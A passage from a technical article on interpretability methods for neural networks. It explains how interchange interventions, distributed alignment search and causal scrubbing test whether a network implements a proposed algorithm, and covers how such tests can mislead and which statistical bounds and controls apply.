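for every input x and every intervention I that has a translation. N(x, I) is the network's state when it runs on x with the intervention in place, and A(τ(x), τ(I)) is the algorithm's state when it runs on the translated input with the translated intervention. On the left, the tester intervenes on the network and then translates the result. On the right, the tester translates first and then intervenes on the algorithm. Both orders have to give the same result.

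In the equality example, the left side means pasting the source's activations into the base run and reading off the variables. The right side means running the algorithm on (1, 1, 2, 3) and setting a = b to false. If the algorithm is a causal abstraction, both sides give false for a = b, false for c = d, and true for the answer.

Some interventions on a network don't match any intervention on the algorithm. For example, setting one of the eight units that carry a = b to an arbitrary number may not correspond to making the variable either true or false. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) therefore count an intervention on the network only if it fixes some of the algorithm's variables at definite values and leaves the others free. They also require every permitted intervention on the algorithm to have a counterpart in the network. The alignment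 map may leave some activations unused, so the network can contain things that the algorithm omits. Kaplan and Craver's requirement allows the same for models of the brain.

Testers usually compare only the final answers after a swap, and they try a sample of swaps because there are too many pairs of inputs to check them all.

### Scoring many swaps

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. If 184 of 200 swaps on the equality network give the predicted answer, the IIA is 92%.

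A score of 92% is weaker evidence than it seems, because swaps with no effect would score about 50%. Suppose that a = b is true in half of the sources, whatever the base. The source and base then have the same value about half the time, and in those cases the algorithm predicts no change. Activations that have no influence on the answer would pass all of these tests and fail the rest. If the 16 failures in the example all fall among the 100 swaps that should have changed the answer, only 84% of those swaps worked.

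A swap with no effect scores higher when the bases and sources are unbalanced. If a = b is true in 10% of bases and 10% of sources, the base and source differ on it in 18% of swaps (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), so a swap with no effect scores 82%. An IIA therefore means little unless the tester also reports this baseline.

The cross-layer transcoder from the hand-built network shows how a surrogate with perfect outputs can score no better than a swap that does nothing. The network computes i from e, f, g and h, while the surrogate computes it directly from the inputs. If we swap e, f, g and h in both systems, the network's i takes the source's value and the surrogate's i keeps the base's, as if nothing had been swapped. The answer is true for 4 of the 16 inputs, so the two agree on 1/16 + 9/16 of all base-source pairs, or 62.5%.

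Sampling also adds uncertainty. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives a bound that holds for any score between 0 and 1. After 200 swaps, the average is within √(ln(2/0.05)/400), or 9.6 percentage points, of the true value with 95% confidence, which gives an interval of 82% to 100% for the IIA in the example. When each swap either matches or fails, an exact calculation narrows this to about 87–95%. Both intervals assume that the tester fixed the number of swaps in advance. A tester who stops when the running score looks good needs a wider interval.

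The score also depends on which swaps the tester samples. Asiaee simplified a classifier of handwritten digits by keeping the 256 of 512 units in one layer whose activations varied most. The simplified network and the original gave the same answer 99.0% of the time when each of these units had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%.

### Telling rival algorithms apart

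Swaps can distinguish algorithms that give the same answer to every input. One rival for the equality task keeps only the identity of the first object as an intermediate variable and does all the comparing in its last step. If we swap that variable, the last step compares the source's first object with the base's second. For the base input (1, 1, 2, 3), the two algorithms predict:

| Source | After swapping "a = b" | After swapping the identity of a |
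|---|---|---|
| (4, 5, 6, 7) | true | true |
| (4, 4, 6, 7) | false | true |

With the first source, both algorithms predict a flip. With the second, a = b stays true, so the main algorithm predicts no change, but the rival compares 4 with 1, which differ, and predicts a flip. A tester whose sources all had a ≠ b would learn almost nothing about which algorithm the network uses, because the algorithms would disagree only when the source's first object equaled the base's second.

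Another rival computes a = b as an intermediate variable but doesn't compute c = d until the last step. It makes the same prediction as the main algorithm for every swap of a = b, so only swaps that involve c = d can test whether the network also computes c = d as an intermediate variable. Both descriptions can be true, since one is just less detailed than the other. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows that several quite different algorithms can also pass the test on the same network, so a pass rules out only the rivals that made different predictions.

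### When no unit carries the variable

Early tests assumed that each variable has its own group of units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use another AND network to show how this can go wrong. Rounded to two decimals, its units are

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and it answers true if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. Again it is right on all four inputs. Suppose we align the variable for x₁ with h₁, and swap it from source (1, 1) into base (0, 1). The activations become 0.60 and 0.94, which add up to 1.54, so the network answers false when the algorithm predicts true.

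The fault is in the alignment. The layer has turned the two inputs through 20 degrees, so each unit holds a mixture of both. If we turn the activations back, we get

0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = x₁

−0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ = x₂

apart from rounding. Swapping the first of these combinations, and then turning the result forward again, gives the activations for (1, 1), and the network answers true. Every other swap now matches as well. The network did compute AND from two separate variables, but they lay along directions that mix the units.

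Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions automatically. The tester trains a network to do the task, freezes its weights, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Write down an algorithm, and choose a layer and a number of dimensions for each variable.
2. Start with a random rotation R of the layer's activations. A rotation changes the directions along which we measure the activations without stretching or losing anything.
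3. Run the network on a base and a source, and rotate both lists of activations.
4. Replace the chosen coordinates of the base's rotated list with the source's, and leave the other coordinates alone.
5. Undo the rotation and let the network finish.
6. Compare the network's answer with the algorithm's prediction for the same swap, and adjust R slightly to bring them closer.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 with many pairs, then measure the IIA.

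For a single variable, steps 3 to 5 turn the base's activations into

R⁻¹(P₀Rh_base + P₁Rh_source)

where P₁ keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero, and P₀ does the reverse. Only R changes during the search. Coordinates that the tester assigns to no variable form a leftover part, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes as holding activity with no effect on behaviour. The original method also left the tester to try different sizes for each variable's part. A later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the size along with the rotation, and its creators applied it to the language model Alpaca.

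Limiting the map to a rotation matters because, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can align any network with any algorithm, as Sutter and colleagues prove.

### What the search found

In 2023, Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a ReLU network with three hidden layers that they had trained on the equality task. Random lists of numbers stood for the objects, and the network answered correctly even for objects it had not met in training. These are the IIAs for a network with 16 units per layer and eight dimensions per variable:

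| Proposed variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a = b, and whether c = d | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Whether a = b only | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| Identity of a | 52% | 53% | 51% |

The labels were balanced, so chance is 50%. The main algorithm matches perfectly in the first layer, and the rival that stores the first object's identity does no better than chance in any layer. By the later layers, the network may have already combined the two equalities into an answer, leaving no separate variables to swap. But the difference between layers is uncertain, since Sutter and colleagues report that it disappears with more flexible alignment maps.

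The main algorithm would have looked wrong without a rotation. A search through groups of neighbouring units in the first layer reached an IIA of only 60%, and matching the learned directions to the closest single units reached 73%. Searching all groups would be slow even in a small network, because there are about 600 million ways to choose 16 units from 32.

The table gives the best of three searches, scored on the examples used to train the rotation, so its scores are somewhat inflated. Geiger and colleagues also ran the search on untrained networks that answer at random. The search could not raise the IIA in small networks but could in very wide ones, so a high score is more convincing when the layer is small.

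Even a perfect IIA may not show what information a set of directions encodes. The part of the first layer that seems to encode a = b might instead encode the identities of a and b, with the comparison happening later. Geiger and colleagues tested this by keeping the first rotation and learning a second one inside that part to look for the identity of a. The IIA was about 51%, no better than chance, which supports the claim that the network stores the relation itself.

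The same check gave a different result on a language task. Geiger and colleagues used a version of the language model BERT that decides whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. For example, "in a taxi" implies "in a car", but "not in a car" implies "not in a taxi". The algorithm has one variable for whether there is a negation and another for whether the first word implies the second. In the ninth of BERT's twelve layers, DAS found an alignment with an IIA of 100%, while the closest single units scored 51%. But the part that seemed to carry the relation between the words split into two parts that carried the words themselves, with an IIA of up to 98%. BERT represented the two words separately at that layer, so the variable for whether the first implies the second was a more abstract description of what BERT stored there.

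### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed a related test called causal scrubbing. It starts with a hypothesis about which parts of a network matter for a task and what each part represents. The tester replaces each part's activations with activations from another input that is equivalent under the hypothesis, then checks whether the network still does the task well. Causal scrubbing therefore tests whether changes that should be harmless under the hypothesis are harmless, whereas an interchange intervention usually tests whether a particular change has a particular effect.

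Suppose the hypothesis for the equality network is that one part of the first layer carries whether a = b, another carries whether c = d, and the rest is irrelevant. For the base (1, 1, 2, 3), the tester could take the first part's activations from (4, 4, 6, 7), where a = b is also true, and the second part's from (5, 8, 3, 9), where c = d is also false. The remaining activations could come from any input. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still answer false, and its accuracy over many bases should not fall. If the tester has picked the wrong part for a = b, the activations that carry it will come from unrelated inputs, and accuracy will drop.

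The test is easier to pass when the hypothesis permits fewer replacements. If the hypothesis is that the first part carries the exact identities of a and b, only inputs with the same a and b can supply replacements, so the tester changes very little. If it is that every detail of every activation matters, the tester can't replace anything and the hypothesis always passes. The tester can use causal scrubbing to find that a hypothesis leaves something out, but has to judge separately whether it claims enough. Asiaee places the method between tests of a simplified model and measurements of how much chosen components matter.

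### Training a network to match an algorithm

Researchers can also use swaps in training. In interchange intervention training, which Geiger and colleagues proposed in 2021, researchers choose an algorithm, decide which units should carry each variable, and adjust the network's weights until swaps give the answers that the algorithm predicts. The first AND network, which failed six of its 32 tests, passed all of them after one step of this training. The step raised its weights and lowered its threshold slightly, and left its four ordinary answers unchanged. If the training error reaches zero, the algorithm is guaranteed to be a causal abstraction of the network, but this rarely happens in practice.

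Geiger and colleagues tested the method on images made of four handwritten digits in a square. The correct output is the top right digit if the top left digit is 0 to 3, the bottom left if it is 4 to 6, and the bottom right if it is 7 to 9. The training images left out some digits in some positions, but the test images included them.

| Training | Correct on test images | IIA on test images |
|---|---|---|
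| Ordinary | 0.00% | 20.60% |
| Ordinary, with extra images made by swapping digits | 90.90% | 92.00% |
| Interchange intervention training | 93.93% | 94.85% |

The ordinary network got 99.10% of its training images right, so matching outputs on those images did not show how it would behave on new combinations. But the extra images brought nearly all of the improvement without any swapping of internal states, which added only about three points to each score. The gain also depended on swaps between positions, such as putting the activations for a top right digit where those for a bottom left digit belong. Without these swaps, accuracy on test images was 0.09%. They probably helped by exposing the network to digits in positions where those digits never appeared in the training images.

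A language task gave clearer evidence that a network can give right answers without using the intended mechanism. The network, another version of BERT, had to classify the relation between two sentences, and the intended algorithm did this by first finding the relation between matching phrases. Training on extra sentences produced nearly perfect answers but a very low IIA. Interchange intervention training brought both accuracy and IIA close to 100%, provided that the variable was placed in the middle layers or later. A low IIA shows only that the variable is missing from the place the researchers chose, so the network trained on extra sentences could have held it elsewhere. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which uses this training method for patients with type 1 diabetes, also warns that different choices of place can give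 different results.

This training changes the network to fit the surrogate, so it suits someone who is building a network and wants it to be readable. An auditor with a finished network needs a method that fits the surrogate to the network instead.

### Training a surrogate to match a network

In *Causal Distillation for Language Models*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2021) trained a six-layer student network to match its 12-layer teacher, BERT, both on ordinary text and after swaps of internal activations. At each training step, they picked a student layer and the teacher layers aligned with it, and in both networks replaced the activations at 30% of word positions with those from another sentence. They then adjusted the student so that its predictions for a missing word came closer to the teacher's. In one of their illustrations, the teacher fills a gap with "pizza" after a swap and the student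 fills it with "salad", so training pushes the student towards "pizza".

They compared this student with one trained by ordinary distillation on the same text. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts missing words, was 13.45, compared with 15.69 for the other student. Its average score on GLUE, a collection of language tests, was 77.14 compared with 75.80, and it got 71.94% of answers exactly right on a question-answering test, compared with 70.23%. These improvements in language tasks are small but consistent, and each figure is an average of 15 runs. However, anyone who wanted to study the student in place of the teacher would also need to know how often the two still agree after swaps on new sentences, which these tests don't measure. The student is also no easier to interpret than the teacher, apart from being smaller.

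*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) trains a surrogate that writes explanations of its predictions. The original network classifies images paired with text, for example by deciding whether a meme is offensive. A small language model receives the classifier's internal representation of the input and writes a sentence of explanation. Another component turns the language model's output back into a list of numbers, from which a copy of the classifier's final layers predicts a label. Training rewards sentences like those in a set of example explanations and rewards the copy for giving the classifier's label. The full method also rewards the copy for having weights similar to those of the original layers and for giving the same label as those layers after swaps of 20% of the units.

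For one meme classifier, the surrogate's labels agreed with the classifier's about 99% of the time with or without the last two rewards. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues then changed the internal representation just enough to change the classifier's label, and checked whether the surrogate's label changed to match. On their combined score out of 100, the surrogate trained only to write explanations and match labels got 10.53 and the full method got 52.65, a difference that did not show up in ordinary label agreement.

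The combined score measures both how often the surrogate gives a usable label after the change and how often that label is right. Almost all of the gain came from the first, which rose from 6% to 50%. Among the usable labels, the surrogate trained to match outputs did better, scoring 68 against 55. The full method had the best combined score in 10 of 12 pairings of classifier and dataset. However, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues designed the score themselves, and their comparison does not separate the effect of the swaps from that of the similar weights.

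The surrogate's explanations sometimes suggested that the classifier used shortcuts. After a classifier answered "yes" when asked whether a picture showed a storm, the full method's explanation was that the picture was black and white, while the simpler surrogate's mentioned the sky and clouds, as a person would. Two people rated 150 explanations and found the full method's slightly more closely related to the classifier's answers (2.49 out of 5 against 2.29) and slightly less fluent. But the swaps take place only in the classifier's final layers and their copy, and none of them tests whether an explanation is true. The surrogate could have passed every swap even if the classifier had ignored the picture's colours. Checking the explanation would require giving the classifier a colour version of the same picture and seeing whether its answer changed.

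## How an alignment test can pass without a shared mechanism

A high IIA is good evidence of a shared mechanism only if a network that worked differently would have scored lower. Sometimes such a network would score just as high, and the most general reason is that the alignment map itself can perform the algorithm's computation.

### When the alignment map supplies the answers

An alignment map has to be reversible, so that the tester can undo it after a swap. A rotation is reversible, but so are many far more complicated functions. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the tester may use any reversible function, every algorithm for a task passes the swap test on every network that meets five conditions:

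- someone could number all the possible inputs, as with all texts or all images of a given size;
- different inputs produce different activations in every layer;
- in every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would make the network give it;
- the network has enough layers and units to hold each of the algorithm's variables in its own place, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer;
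- the network does the task correctly.

The counting network fails the second condition because inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the same activations, 1 and 0. Larger networks seem to meet it. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random weights almost certainly do, if rounding is ignored.

The AND network that failed six of its 32 tests meets all five conditions and is small enough to show how the proof works. It computes h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂, and answers true if they add up to more than 1. Suppose a tester proposes a roundabout algorithm that first checks whether x₁ equals x₂, then answers true if they are equal and x₁ is 1. This algorithm gives the right answer for all four inputs, but the network never computes whether its inputs are equal.

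The tester numbers the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4, and chooses a map that turns the activations for input k into the pair (k, k). The first number is meant to encode whether x₁ equals x₂, and the second is meant to encode everything else. The tester swaps the first number from source (0, 0) into base (1, 0), which gives the pair (1, 2). The algorithm predicts true, because x₁ equals x₂ in the source and x₁ is 1 in the base. No input produces the pair (1, 2), so the tester can choose which activations it converts back to. If the tester chooses 0.6 and 0.6, the sum is 1.2 and the network outputs true, as predicted.

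There are 12 mixed pairs like this one. The algorithm predicts true for three of them and false for nine, and the tester can choose suitable activations for each. The IIA is then 100%, but only because the tester looked up the algorithm's answer for every swap and wrote it into the map.

The general proof does the same thing layer by layer. A single real number can identify any item in a numbered list, so each coordinate can identify the whole input, which determines the value of any variable. Swapping coordinates then creates combinations that no input produces, and the map sends each one to activations that lead to the predicted answer. There are always enough such activations, because activations that clearly favour one answer still give that answer after a small change.

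A rotation could not have produced this result in the AND network. Both activations are 0 on input (0, 0), so swapping in one rotated coordinate from that input sets the coordinate to 0, which cannot lengthen the base's activation vector, (0.45, 0.05). The entries of a vector no longer than this sum to at most about 0.64, so the network would still output false.

### What flexible maps did in practice

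The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one, using reversible neural networks of different sizes. On the equality task, the most complex maps reached an IIA of more than 80% on a small network with random weights, where chance is 50%. That network could not do the task, so it did not meet the theorem's conditions. As the network was trained, simpler maps also began to score well.

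They then tested language models from the Pythia family, with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was introduced first or second. Only the two larger models learned the task, but the flexible maps aligned the algorithm with models of all four sizes. The alignment was perfect when the models had random weights, and somewhat worse for the two small models after training. The largest model began to show skill at the task around training step 3,000, but the biggest map had a nearly perfect IIA from the start. The IIA of a rotation rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy.

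The most telling experiment used small networks whose mechanism Sutter and colleagues had installed themselves. The task was to decide whether

(A and B) or (B and C)

where A, B and C each say whether two objects match. An equivalent rule is B and (A or C). Using interchange intervention training, they taught a network to hold the variables "A and B" and "B and C" in its second layer. With a rotation, that algorithm had a perfect IIA there and the equivalent rule scored about 75%. With a flexible map, the difference almost vanished. When they installed the second rule instead, the rotation again favoured the installed algorithm, with about 65% for its rival, and the flexible map gave both a perfect score. So the swap test distinguished the mechanisms only because Sutter and colleagues had restricted the map.

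On the equality task, the algorithm that stores the identity of the first object stayed near 50% with every kind of map, even the flexible ones, although the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists. Sutter and colleagues found that a map could reach 99% on a training set of only 1,000 swaps but could not get above 55% on the full set of 1,280,000, probably because it was too small to memorise so many. Memorising was also hard because the network's first layer kept the equalities but nearly discarded information about the objects. In that layer, the closest activations from inputs that agreed on both equalities were about 20 times closer together than the closest from inputs that did not.

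### Which maps should count

Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. It requires perfect knowledge of the network and of every swap, and the theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. In their main Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new, but the names in them could also appear in training. When they tested only on names that were not in the training data, they could no longer align the algorithm with the random 410-million-parameter model. With the trained model, the flexible map still scored perfectly and the rotation fairly well. This suggests that the map for the random model had learned something about particular names, while the map for the trained model had found something the model uses for names in general.

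The theorem revives an old problem in philosophy. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, recall that early accounts of how a physical system carries out a computation required only some mapping between the system's states and the program's. "Triviality arguments" then convinced many philosophers that this requirement was too lax. Geiger, Harding and Icard propose causal abstraction as a stricter account but recognise that it leaves open which mappings are admissible.

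A modest change of variables can turn one algorithm into another. Suppose one circuit applies the main algorithm for the equality task to four bits. A second circuit records whether a = b, computes and records the final answer directly from all four bits, and copies that answer to its output. Changing the record of a = b has no effect on the output because no later step uses it. We can define a new variable that is true when the record of a = b matches the recorded answer. On every input, this variable is true exactly when c = d. If we describe the second circuit using the record of a = b and the new variable, it behaves exactly like the first under every intervention. To change a = b while keeping c = d fixed in this description, we have to change both of the circuit's original records at once.

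Geiger and colleagues hold that an explanation answers questions about what would happen if things were different, and argue that disputes over mappings are best explored in connection with generalization and prediction. By that standard, the map for the AND network explains nothing, because its maker had to know the prediction for each swap beforehand. The test with new names applies the same standard to a learned map. The test is not conclusive, because the flexible map also passed it on the trained model, and a map can generalize well while still doing part of the computation.

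Sutter and colleagues advise testers to restrict the map to rotations if they have reason to believe the network stores the variable along fixed directions. Otherwise, testers face what the researchers call the non-linear representation dilemma. Some networks store information in more complicated ways, so a rotation can miss a variable the network stores, but a flexible map can find one it doesn't store. Nobody has a principled rule for how complex the map may be. Sutter and colleagues also found that rotations sometimes had an IIA above the network's own accuracy, which suggests that even a rotation can learn part of the task.

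### Directions the network does not normally use

A rotation can also find a direction that changes the network's answer even though the network doesn't use that direction to compute it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show how this follows from ordinary geometry in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

Suppose a network has to output x, which is always 1 or −1. It passes x straight to the output, and a layer on the side has two units, h₁ = x and h₂ = 0. The output is

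x + 2h₂

so nothing reads h₁, and h₂ could affect the output but never does. This side layer plays no part in getting the answer.

Now suppose we swap the coordinate along the diagonal direction, in which h₁ and h₂ increase together, from a source with x = 1 into a base with x = −1. The base's activations are (−1, 0) and the source's are (1, 0), so their coordinates along the diagonal differ by √2. The swap adds 1 to each of the base's activations, giving (0, 1). The output becomes −1 + 2 = 1, which is the source's answer. The reverse swap also gives the source's answer, so the diagonal has an IIA of 100%. But swapping h₁ alone, h₂ alone or the whole layer doesn't change the output.

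The activations differ between the inputs along h₁, but changing them in that direction doesn't affect the output. Changes along h₂ would affect the output, but the activations never differ in that direction. The diagonal combines the two, so a swap along it uses the difference in h₁ to move the activations along h₂, which changes the output. Alignment search is likely to find such directions because it adjusts the map until swaps change the output as the algorithm predicts.

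This can happen in many ways in an MLP block. In GPT-2 small, each block has 3,072 units but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so changes to the units' activations along at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on what it writes. Makelov and colleagues ran alignment search on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. They found a direction in an MLP block that seemed to carry the names' positions, although an earlier analysis had concluded that this block contributes almost nothing to the task.

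A similar problem affects factual recall. Researchers can change a fact that a language model gives, such as the location of a landmark, by slightly editing one block's weights. Other researchers had noticed that such edits work even on blocks that don't seem to hold the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that a swap along one direction is approximately equivalent to such an edit, so the edit can also work by activating a dormant pathway. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of where the model stored the fact.

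Makelov and colleagues do not reject swaps along single directions. In the task with two names, they found a direction in the residual stream that carries the position information and confirmed its role with further experiments on how the model uses it. They consider swaps in the residual stream less prone to the illusion than swaps inside an MLP block.

In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and others argued that the illusions came from how Makelov and colleagues evaluated their directions rather than from a basic flaw in the method. They also argued that whether something counts as an illusion depends on how one defines a cause. Geiger, who helped develop alignment search, is also an author of the conference version of the paper the reply criticises.

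The two-unit layer shows why the definition matters. Its activations can also be described by two diagonal coordinates, one for the direction in which h₁ and h₂ rise together and one for the direction in which h₁ rises as h₂ falls. Both coordinates carry x, but the first adds it to the output and the second subtracts it, so they always cancel. On this description, the layer does represent x, and a swap along the first diagonal reveals a real effect that the second normally cancels. Someone could use that effect to control the network. But Makelov and colleagues are right about how the network ordinarily gets its answer, because removing the layer would not change the output.

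Swapping the whole layer as well as the direction exposes the problem in this example. If swapping the direction changes the answer but swapping the whole layer does not, the direction is suspect. However, swapping a whole component can seem to have no effect even when the model normally relies on it, because some language models have backup components that take over when another fails.

### States that no input produces

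A swap can also put a network in a state that no input produces. In the AND network, the two-unit layer's activations are always (1, 0) or (−1, 0), but the diagonal swap gives (0, 1). Training did not constrain the network's behavior in that state.

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), Grant and colleagues found that common interventions often push activations outside the range a network normally produces. They call this harmless if it affects only parts of the activations that later layers don't use, and harmful if it activates a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs. They also changed how they trained the alignment map to keep swapped states closer to ordinary ones.

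The definition of causal abstraction leaves open whether unusual states should count. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that one version covers only interventions constrained by what happens on real inputs, while a more general version allows others.

An unusual state can still be a fair test. If we copy the second unit's activation in the counting network from input (1, 1) into a run on (0, 0), the activations become 0 and 1 and the output is −2. No input of zeros and ones produces these activations or this output. Someone who said that the output is the first activation minus twice the second would have predicted −2 without adjusting anything to fit the result, which is good evidence for their account. When alignment search matches the predicted answers on unusual states, however, it may have done so by choosing a direction that leads to states with those answers.

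Testers can often check for this. In the equality task, swapping the value of a = b from (4, 5, 6, 6) into (1, 1, 2, 3) should make the network represent both pairs as unequal, as it should for ordinary inputs such as (1, 2, 3, 4). The tester can therefore compare the activations after the swap with the activations on those inputs. A large difference suggests that the swap also changed something else.

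A small gap does not prove that the map is sound. In the AND network, the tester could have mapped the pair (1, 2) to 0.501 and 0.55 instead of 0.6 and 0.6. Those values are almost exactly the activations on (1, 1), so the swapped state would look ordinary, but the map would still have supplied the answer.

### Too few swaps, or favourable ones

Testers often stop when the score looks convincing, try several layers, or look for swaps that fail. The margin of 9.6 points for 200 swaps does not account for these practices. Asiaee's proposed method, certified interventional fidelity, gives error bounds that remain valid under them. The tester first states which inputs and swaps the score is meant to represent, then calculates how far the observed score could be from the true average over them.

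To allow for repeated checks, the method divides a 5% chance of error among all the points at which the tester might stop. It assigns about 3.0% to the first swap, a quarter of that to the second, a ninth of it to the third, and so on, which adds up to 5% however long the test runs. After n swaps, the margin is

√(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n), where δₙ = 0.05 × 6/(π²n²)

After 200 swaps, the margin is 19.2 points, twice what it would be for a number fixed in advance. If the observed interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) were 92%, we could conclude only that the true value is above about 73%.

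A second version of the method, based on betting, is much tighter when nearly all swaps match. To test the claim that a simplified network disagrees with the original on 10% of swaps, we bet against it, gaining 5% of our money whenever a swap matches and losing 45% whenever one does not. If the claim is true, the bet is fair, since 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1. Repeated fair bets have at most a one in 20 chance of ever multiplying our money by 20, so we can stop as soon as that happens and reject the claim with 95% confidence. If every swap matches, this takes 62 swaps.

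In Asiaee's experiments on the simplified digit classifier from earlier, tested with only mild swaps, the betting method needed 64 swaps to establish a score of at least 90%, while the simpler method needed 1,141. For a 13-head circuit in GPT-2 small, the betting method needed 102 and the simpler method 1,875 to establish that restoring the circuit's activations recovers at least 90% of the model's ability to pick the right name.

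The method also lets testers look for failures without distorting the score. Suppose 10% of the swaps in the stated population are hard, and a network passes all the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones. Its true IIA is 94%. A tester who notices the failures and makes half of the remaining swaps hard would see a score of about 70%. The method corrects this by giving each hard swap a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each easy one a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, which brings the weighted average back to 94%. The same correction would prevent a tester from raising the score by avoiding hard swaps, as long as the tester still tries some of them. Sampling for failures didn't save time when the score was already high, and in one case it roughly doubled the number of swaps needed, from 64 to 131.

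Choosing the best of many results needs a separate correction. If a tester scores 20 alignments on 100 swaps each, and every alignment has a true IIA of 50%, the best will typically score about 59%. Asiaee's simplest remedy is to divide the allowed chance of error by the number of alignments tried, which here lowers it from 5% to 0.25% for each alignment.

These bounds give an accurate estimate of the score, but the score may still be a poor measure of mechanism. If the tester builds an alignment map like the one for the AND network, more swaps will only make it more certain that the map's IIA is 100%. Asiaee says the method addresses how to estimate a causal quantity, not whether the proposed abstraction captures the network's causal structure.

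### Controls to ask for

Anyone who reads a high IIA should look for five controls, each of which makes it harder for a wrong algorithm to pass:

- A network with random weights. The tester repeats the whole search on an untrained copy, with the same kind of map and the same number of swaps. With the flexible maps and familiar names, the random 410-million-parameter model scored as well as the trained one, so the trained model's score was no evidence of a learned mechanism.
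- A rival algorithm that gives the same answers but makes different predictions about swaps. Scoring both on the same swaps gives the most precise comparison. When Asiaee compared two simplified classifiers this way, their scores differed by 3.3 points. The simpler method had a margin of 6.7 points, too wide to tell them apart, and the betting method had one of 1.6.
- A restricted alignment map. Testers should report the scores for matching single units, for a rotation, and for anything more flexible. If only the flexible map scores well, the map may be doing the work.
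- Held-out inputs that contain new objects or names, and not only new combinations of familiar ones.
- A stated chance level for the same pairs of inputs.

These controls do not catch every false alignment. The diagonal direction in the two-unit layer needs only a rotation, works for every input, and has an IIA of 100%, compared with 50% for a swap that has no effect. Exposing it requires swapping the whole layer or checking that the swapped activations resemble ones the network produces on its own.

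## How many algorithms pass the same test

More than one algorithm can pass a swap test on the same network, even if the alignment map does none of the computing. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues counted these algorithms by studying a network small enough that they could try every candidate.

They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute the XOR of two inputs. The network has 18 connections, so there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to choose which to keep. They looked for explanations in two ways.

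Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in a network, each of which reproduced the network's behaviour on its own. They then looked for readings of each circuit. A reading labels each unit's activations as 0 or 1 and gives the unit a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fits the labels. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or about 45,500 in total.

The other way is to start from an algorithm and search for units that could carry its variables. Méloux and colleagues did this for two candidate XOR algorithms. They counted a mapping as perfect if its IIA was 100%, and as minimal if it had no unnecessary units. They found 159 perfect minimal mappings in total for the two algorithms.

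### Two readings of one network

A small example shows how readings can multiply. Suppose a network's first hidden layer computes

u = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

v = ReLU(2 − x₁ − x₂)

and the rest of the network outputs the smaller of u and v. One reading counts a unit as on if its activation is above 0.5. Another puts the cut-off at 1.5.

| x₁, x₂ | u | v | On, with cut-off 0.5 | On, with cut-off 1.5 | Output |
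|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | v | v | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | u and v | neither | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | u and v | neither | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | u | u | 0 |

With the lower cut-off, u is an OR gate, v is a NAND gate (on unless both inputs are 1), and the answer is 1 when both units are on. With the higher cut-off, u is an AND gate, v is a NOR gate (on only when both inputs are 0), and the answer is 1 when neither unit is on. Both readings give the right answer for every input, but they are incompatible because on (0, 1), u is on in one reading and off in the other.

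Swapping a unit's value between runs can distinguish the two readings. If we copy u from (0, 1) into a run on (0, 0), u is 1, v is 2, and the network outputs 1. The reading with the lower cut-off predicts this, because both units are on. The reading with the higher cut-off predicts 0, because v is on. The reading with the lower cut-off is also right for every other swap of u or v.

Some of the counts therefore rest on criteria weaker than causal abstraction. A reading only has to fit what the circuit does on ordinary inputs, so many of the 45,500 readings might fail a swap test. This concern applies less to the 159 mappings, which had already passed one.

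### What stricter tests can rule out

A series of forum posts in 2026 repeated the enumeration on an even smaller XOR network, with two hidden layers of two tanh units each, and applied increasingly strict tests. Several circuits gave the right answer for all four inputs. Selecting for the fewest connections still left more than one circuit, because some tied for the fewest but had their connections in different places.

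The researchers first compared only the circuits' outputs, but on more inputs, including noisy ones and values far outside the usual range, such as 10 instead of 1. When they had trained the network on noisy inputs, its two leading circuits, 34 and 44, remained tied. When they had trained it without noise, the tests separated the circuits more but gave conflicting results, because circuit 44 handled noise better and circuit 47 handled unusual inputs better. The researchers could rule out any circuit that gave a wrong answer, but they could not choose among the best of the rest by comparing outputs alone.

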